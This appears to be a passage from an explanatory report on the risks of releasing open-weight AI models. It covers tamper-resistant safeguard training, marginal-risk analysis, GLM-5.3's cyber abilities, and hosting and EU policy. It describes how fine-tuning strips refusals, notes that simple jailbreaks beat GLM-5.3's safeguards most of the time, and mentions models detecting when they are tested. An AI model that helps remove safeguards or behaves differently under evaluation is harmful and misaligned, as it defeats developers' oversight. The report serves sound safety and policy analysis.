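Developers who have already pretrained a model can try to make its safeguards harder to remove. *Circuit breaking*, the best alternative that O'Brien and colleagues tested, scrambles the model's internal activity on harmful material and leaves the rest alone. In simplified form, it makes small the quantity

$$a\,\max\!\big(0,\;\cos(h_\theta(x_{\text{bad}}),\,h_0(x_{\text{bad}}))\big) \;+\; b\,\big\|h_\theta(x_{\text{ok}})-h_0(x_{\text{ok}})\big\|.$$

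Here $h_0$ is the original model's internal activity on a piece of text, $h_\theta$ is the activity of the model in training, and $a$ and $b$ set the balance between the two terms. The cosine is 1 when two patterns point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The first term pushes activity on harmful text $x_{\text{bad}}$ away from its old pattern, and the second keeps activity on harmless text $x_{\text{ok}}$ where it was. The model gets worse at using the dangerous knowledge, but later training can restore the old pattern fairly easily.

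In another approach, called TAR, the developer trains the model against simulated attempts to remove its safeguards, adjusting the weights so that these attempts achieve less.

Hossain and colleagues ran the same test on seven defences of this general kind, using three models with 8 billion parameters each. They scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for answers that were more compliant, specific and convincing. An undefended Llama 3 assistant averaged 0.85 after malicious alteration. Four of the defences changed the score by at most 0.04 on Llama 3 and Qwen3. TAR lowered Llama 3's score to 0.79 but had no effect on the other two models.

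Two more defences made the Llama models much less capable. Scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question, fell from 38–46% to 7–9%, about what guessing would achieve. The altered models still averaged at least 0.70 for harmfulness. A version of TAR released by its developers scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro, against 45% without the defence, though part of that loss came from answers in the wrong format.

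Defences worked better against weaker attacks. After Hossain and colleagues tuned the Booster defence for a much milder attack, Qwen3's harmfulness score fell from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, every version of the two defences they tuned still scored at least 0.82. A defence called CRL also gave some protection against accidental harm, with an average score of 0.26 after harmless training, compared with 0.35 for the undefended model. Resistant training may therefore be more useful for protecting honest users who adapt a model than for stopping determined attackers.

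These results are far less encouraging than those published by the developers of such defences. Hossain and colleagues cite Casper and colleagues as saying that papers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, while tests by other researchers find that the best methods last several hundred. Each team had chosen its own attacks and measures, and a defence tuned against one attack can fail against another. Hossain and colleagues tried many settings for every attack on every model, which is closer to what a persistent attacker would do.

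*Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) has the more limited goal of releasing a model that works normally but cannot learn one designated skill from new data. This would address a gap left by filtering, since a model that never learned a subject in pretraining can still be taught it later.

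## How much danger does a release add, and how have hosts and governments responded?

A developer who publishes a model's weights has to assume that somebody will remove its safeguards. How much this matters depends on what that person could already do without the model. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) define *marginal risk* as the extra danger to society from deliberate misuse of an open model, compared with closed models or older technology such as web search.

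Releasing a small assistant such as Alpaca probably added little danger. The added danger is harder to dismiss for the strongest open-weight models of 2026, which can attack software almost as well as some models that American companies have kept restricted.

### What the comparison involves

Kapoor and colleagues start by defining a specific threat, including who would misuse the model, with what resources, and how. They then ask how much of this harm already happens with existing tools and which defences already limit it. An analyst needs these answers before assessing how much harm the open model adds, how easily people could defend against it, and which assumptions the estimate depends on.

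They checked seven published studies of misuse against these steps and found that only one covered them all. The other six could still be right about the danger, but they did not by themselves show that open models had increased it.

The paper, from early 2024, works through two examples and reaches opposite conclusions. In one, on automated searches for software flaws, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low. Attackers and defenders had already used automated tools for such searches for years, and the researchers knew of no evidence that malicious users had automated them with an open model.

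They judged that releasing image generators openly added considerable danger of sexualised images of people who have not consented. Such images were not new, and one earlier bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced more than 100,000. But people could adapt an open generator to depict a particular person, and anyone could then run the result on a laptop or phone, whereas a company that runs a closed generator can block such requests. The images had already harmed real people, and good defences were hard to find.

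The method does not compare a release's benefits with its risks, and it cannot cover dangers nobody has thought of. Developers have also been slow to adopt it. Nearly three years later, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that most evaluations still do not systematically compare a model with existing tools.

### A small copied assistant

Taori and colleagues named spam, fraud and disinformation as possible misuses of Alpaca's public demo. In March 2023 a fraudster could already write deceptive messages by hand, use ChatGPT for free, or pay for text-davinci-003, the model that wrote Alpaca's training data. Existing email filters could catch deceptive messages whether a person or a model wrote them.

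Alpaca mainly added privacy, because a fraudster could run it on their own computer, where no company could see the requests, refuse them or close the account. That has some value to a criminal, but a fraud also needs targets, a way past the filters and a way to collect the money. Alpaca helped little with those, so its marginal risk was probably low. This conclusion doesn't extend to the recipe, since the same cheap training on a much stronger base model would produce a much more capable assistant.

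Taori and colleagues made a similar argument, without using the term, when they announced Alpaca. They accepted that publishing the recipe would show more people, including malicious ones, what was possible, but hoped it would also prompt researchers to work on defences. They thought that once the recipe was public, releasing the data, code and weights would add minimal risk, because the recipe was simple to follow. The argument is reasonable for a model that costs under $600 to make, but it takes for granted the decision to publish the recipe, which was the largest step.

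Taori and colleagues gave three reasons for restricting Alpaca to non-commercial research: Meta's licence for LLaMA required it, OpenAI's terms forbade competing models, and they had not designed adequate safety measures. Only the last reason concerns danger, and a licence is a weak protection against it because, as Kapoor and colleagues point out, such restrictions are hard to enforce and easy for malicious users to ignore. The demonstration had a content filter and a *watermark*, a statistical pattern in the text that lets others detect with some probability that Alpaca wrote it. Taori and colleagues acknowledged that anyone with the weights could get round both.

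The Dromedary paper has only a short statement on misuse and bias, whereas Alpaca's announcement has a section on the decision to release. Sun and colleagues published their code, their LoRA weights and the training data Dromedary had generated, mainly to encourage research on aligning models with less supervision. They also wrote that a wider group should revise the 16 principles in future, a concern more about whose values a model follows than about misuse.

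The brevity probably mattered little in practice. Dromedary's LoRA file only works with LLaMA-65B, which had already leaked. The file makes that model more likely to choose harmless answers, so someone who wanted an unrestrained model would have done better to use LLaMA-65B alone.

### Testing a model as an attacker might change it

By August 2025, when OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models, a brief statement was no longer enough. Ordinary safety tests measure a model as its developer built it, but OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes a test of what an attacker could do by retraining the model. Before the release, OpenAI's researchers trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in two dangerous areas, biology and cybersecurity, and compared it with other open and closed models.

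The retrained gpt-oss did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had rated below "High", the level at which its safety policy calls for stronger precautions in these areas. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might slightly increase what people could do in biology, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. OpenAI says these results contributed to its decision to release the weights.

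The comparison with other open-weight models comes closer to measuring marginal risk than the comparison with o3, because an attacker could already download and retrain those models. OpenAI could monitor and block o3's users, so an attacker could not use o3 as freely as a downloaded model. A weaker model without those controls could therefore still add danger.

However, that baseline rises with every release. If five developers in turn each publish a model 5% more capable than the best open one, each can fairly call its own contribution small, but together they raise the baseline by about 28%. The result also depends on how well OpenAI's researchers drew out dangerous abilities. Someone with better methods or tools might get more from the same weights a year later.

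*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* makes the related point that a comparison at release cannot settle how much harm will follow. It gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, whose stronger reasoning makes misuse more practical if people can get past its safeguards, which further fine-tuning can weaken. It also warns that the latest models increasingly detect when they are being tested. It recommends explicit triggers for new comparisons, and outside audits and continued monitoring for any open release that exceeds the best closed models.

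### A near-frontier model: GLM-5.3

The hardest case so far is GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. On 14 August 2026, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reported that Z.ai would withhold the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Z.ai had trained it specifically to find them. Only selected security partners had access during the delay.

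According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai then released the 320-billion-parameter model under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, require organisations to register before using the companies' most capable models for this kind of work.

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), published on 29 September, describes Anthropic's tests of the model. It compares GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced five months earlier and offered only to trusted defenders because of its skill at cyberattacks.

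In one test, models had to write complete *exploits*, programs that take advantage of a flaw, for known bugs in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. According to *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026), GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 of 410, a difference too small to rank them. In a second test, with 100 tasks based on open-source software, GLM-5.3 took full control of a program's execution in 4% and Mythos Preview in 6%.

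Fasano and colleagues also found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but failed against Claude models with their safeguards in place. 何 (2026) reports in *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* that GLM-5.3 complied with every harmful request in Anthropic's tests once its safeguards were removed. Removing the safeguards therefore changed less than it would have for a well-protected model.

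Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, and the study supports Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos Preview. But others reached broadly similar conclusions. Twelve days earlier, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. In tests by the security firm Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that this was Irregular's best result for an openly available model. Counting an attack as completed after one success is generous, though an attacker who can keep trying may need only one.

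### How much did GLM-5.3 add?

The threat here is a criminal or spy who wants to turn software flaws into working attacks. The best downloadable tool in June was GLM-5.2, Z.ai's previous model. CAISI found its cyber ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February. Both scored zero on the second of Anthropic's tests, while GLM-5.3 scored 4%, so GLM-5.3 offered some ability that GLM-5.2 had not.

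In a separate assessment, CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 also beat GLM-5.2, scoring 32% on ExploitBench, the benchmark of Chrome flaws. CAISI tracks progress through several stages of building an exploit, so this figure may not be comparable with Anthropic's 12%, which counts only complete exploits. GLM-5.3 added less danger to the extent that Kimi K3 could already do the same things.

Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) notes that, even without such a model, researchers can already find many of the bugs that Mythos finds. GLM-5.3 therefore adds least for a well-funded intelligence service, which can hire experts, and most for people who have the motive but not the skill. Attackers must also turn a bug into an exploit, which is the step Anthropic's tests measured.

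The main defence against a known flaw is to install the update that fixes it, and a model that writes exploits quickly gives people less time to do so. Defenders had a head start and had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, but some users may not have installed the fixes.

When Kapoor and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the marginal risk from automated bug-finding was low, they assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically as models improved. By 2026, companies with access to Mythos Preview still had that advantage, but it was less clear that other defenders did. The marginal risk of GLM-5.3 therefore looks higher than the 2024 estimate, and Fasano and colleagues say there is a significant increase in what malicious users can do. None of the tests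 estimates how much harm will follow.

### Measured ability and documented harm

These results all come from tests and simulations, so they show what GLM-5.3 can do when given the task, but not whether criminals have used it to break into anything. The clearest documented harm from open models remains the sexualised images, which people make with image generators far less capable than the latest language models. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) covers a European watchdog's finding that seven of nine leading image tools on the site would produce such images on request. Only 3% had any moderation.

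Some of the best evidence of harm from language models concerns closed ones. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, argues that open models could help criminals with many parts of their work at once, from breaking into a network to spreading through it, but the real cases he cites come from Anthropic's reports on people who misused Claude. In October, CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* mentioned another disclosure, that someone had used Claude in ways that could support work on biological weapons.

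These cases show that a closed model is not a harmless baseline, as Kapoor and colleagues had warned. But Anthropic could report them only because it runs Claude on its own computers and can examine what customers do. Nobody can monitor downloaded models this way, so a small number of documented attacks with open-weight models would be weak evidence that few are happening.

### The arguments for and against release

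Opponents of releasing such models stress that a release is permanent, because Z.ai cannot change copies of GLM-5.3 that people have already downloaded. Z.ai had added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work, but Baptista and Chen note that critics say such measures are harder to enforce once others can alter the model. George Kurtz, head of the security company CrowdStrike, told Stokel-Walker that models without safeguards were "certainly problematic".

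Z.ai argues that restricting the best tools leaves many defenders without them. Anthropic chose who could use Mythos Preview. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai wanted open-source developers and small security teams to have advanced defensive tools too. Fasano and colleagues agree that GLM-5.3 can benefit defenders.

Some of the benefits are unrelated to security. Hospitals and banks can run an open model without sending confidential records to another company. Outside researchers can examine the model and repeat one another's experiments on it. They can also do work that most closed models would block, such as a study cited by Kapoor and colleagues that simulated human behaviour, including toxic speech.

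Supporters also argue that refusing to release one model achieves little if a rival releases a similar one. This is true of small assistants, which many people can make, but less convincing at the frontier, where few developers can pretrain a competitive model and a delay can be useful. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a lag of four to seven months. About five months separated Mythos Preview from Anthropic's study of GLM-5.3, and defenders made real use of that time. Z.ai's two-week delay had the same purpose but left little time to find and fix flaws.

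Much of the disagreement is about whether defenders can repair software faster than attackers can use the same models to exploit it. A large company with automatic updates may be able to, but a small hospital with old, unmaintained equipment may not, even if both can use the model for free.

### What Hugging Face forbids and what it hosts

Once a developer has published a model's weights, the hosting site is one of the few parties that can still limit their spread. Hugging Face's content policy bans models meant to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code, according to 何. In early October 2026, Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 whose page advertised it for offensive cyber operations.

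The same developer's other altered models stayed online, including one that supposedly refuses only 7.5% of harmful requests. Other pages still advertised models for attacks. Stokel-Walker questions how the site applies its own policy and thinks Nvidia's planned purchase makes the question more pressing.

The policy's focus on purpose may be part of the difficulty. A model marketed for attacks clearly breaks the rule. A model with its refusals removed will help with attacks too, but also with a novelist's violent scene or a security tester's authorised work. If moderators judge mainly by the description, a developer can keep a model online by describing it differently.

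Experts interviewed about the altered models disagreed over whether to host them. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a tool for removing safeguards, said most demand came from legitimate research. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert, accepted that such models help professionals investigate flaws, but saw clear risks in giving them away and wanted Hugging Face to discuss its policy. Catherine Flick, a professor who studies ethics and games technology, thought the benefits did not justify the risks. The researcher Andrew Arditi proposed a compromise that would let people customise models without removing nearly every restriction.

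Removing a model from the site would not recall existing copies, but it would make the model harder for casual users to find. This should help most against users with little skill. Kapoor and colleagues made the same distinction for sexualised images in 2024. They thought it was too late to stop general image generators from spreading, but feasible and warranted to crack down on versions tailored to make such images.

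### Washington's concern with Chinese models

Part of the US debate concerns where open models come from. *Red Lines* (2026), a think-tank report from June, counted at least seven Chinese developers with highly capable open-weight systems and called Chinese AI a serious and growing threat to national security. In November, the Republican chairs of two House committees called American companies' growing use of Chinese models a security risk.

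Dependence on Chinese models could harm the companies that use them. Marginal risk usually measures a different danger, the harm that anyone could do to others with a model, which is what worried Fasano and colleagues.

The remedies differ as well. If American companies stopped using Chinese models, they would be less dependent on them, but a criminal could still download GLM-5.3. Strong American open models would give companies another choice but raise the same questions about misuse.

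### The European Union's rules

The EU AI Act regulates open models according to their size and terms of release, wherever they were made. Its rules for *general-purpose models*, which can do a wide range of tasks, began to apply in August 2025, and the Act lets the European Commission enforce them from August 2026.

An open model gets lighter treatment if its licence lets people freely use, change and share it, and if its developer publishes the weights along with information on the model's architecture and use. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 exclude licences that allow only research or non-commercial use, so models released under the original LLaMA or Alpaca terms would not qualify.

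| Developer | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Closed general-purpose model | Technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data |
| Qualifying open model | A copyright policy and a public summary of the training data |
| Open or closed model with *systemic risk* | All of the duties for closed models, plus safety testing, work to reduce risks, reports of serious incidents and protection against theft and tampering |
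| Someone who modifies a model with more than a third of its original training computing | A model developer's duties, limited to the modification |
| Someone who modifies a model with less computing | Normally none of the duties above |

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than $10^{25}$ operations. The Commission can also designate a smaller model. A rough calculation suggests that some leading open-weight models may fall below the line. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, and the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 learned from about 2 trillion tokens:

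$$6 \times (13\times10^{9}) \times (2\times10^{12}) \approx 1.6\times10^{23}.$$

Epoch AI estimated that training Kimi K2.5 took about 36 times as much, or roughly $5.6\times10^{24}$ operations, which is a little over half the threshold. One of the best open-weight models of early 2026 might therefore avoid the strictest duties unless the Commission designated it.

The rule for people who modify models is even more lenient towards small projects. Alpaca's fine-tuning, for example, used about 0.03% of the computing used to train LLaMA 7B, far below the Commission's threshold of one third. The rule spares students and small companies from paperwork meant for large developers. But a hundred training examples can be enough to undo a model's refusals, so someone who publishes a copy without them would normally fall far below the threshold too.
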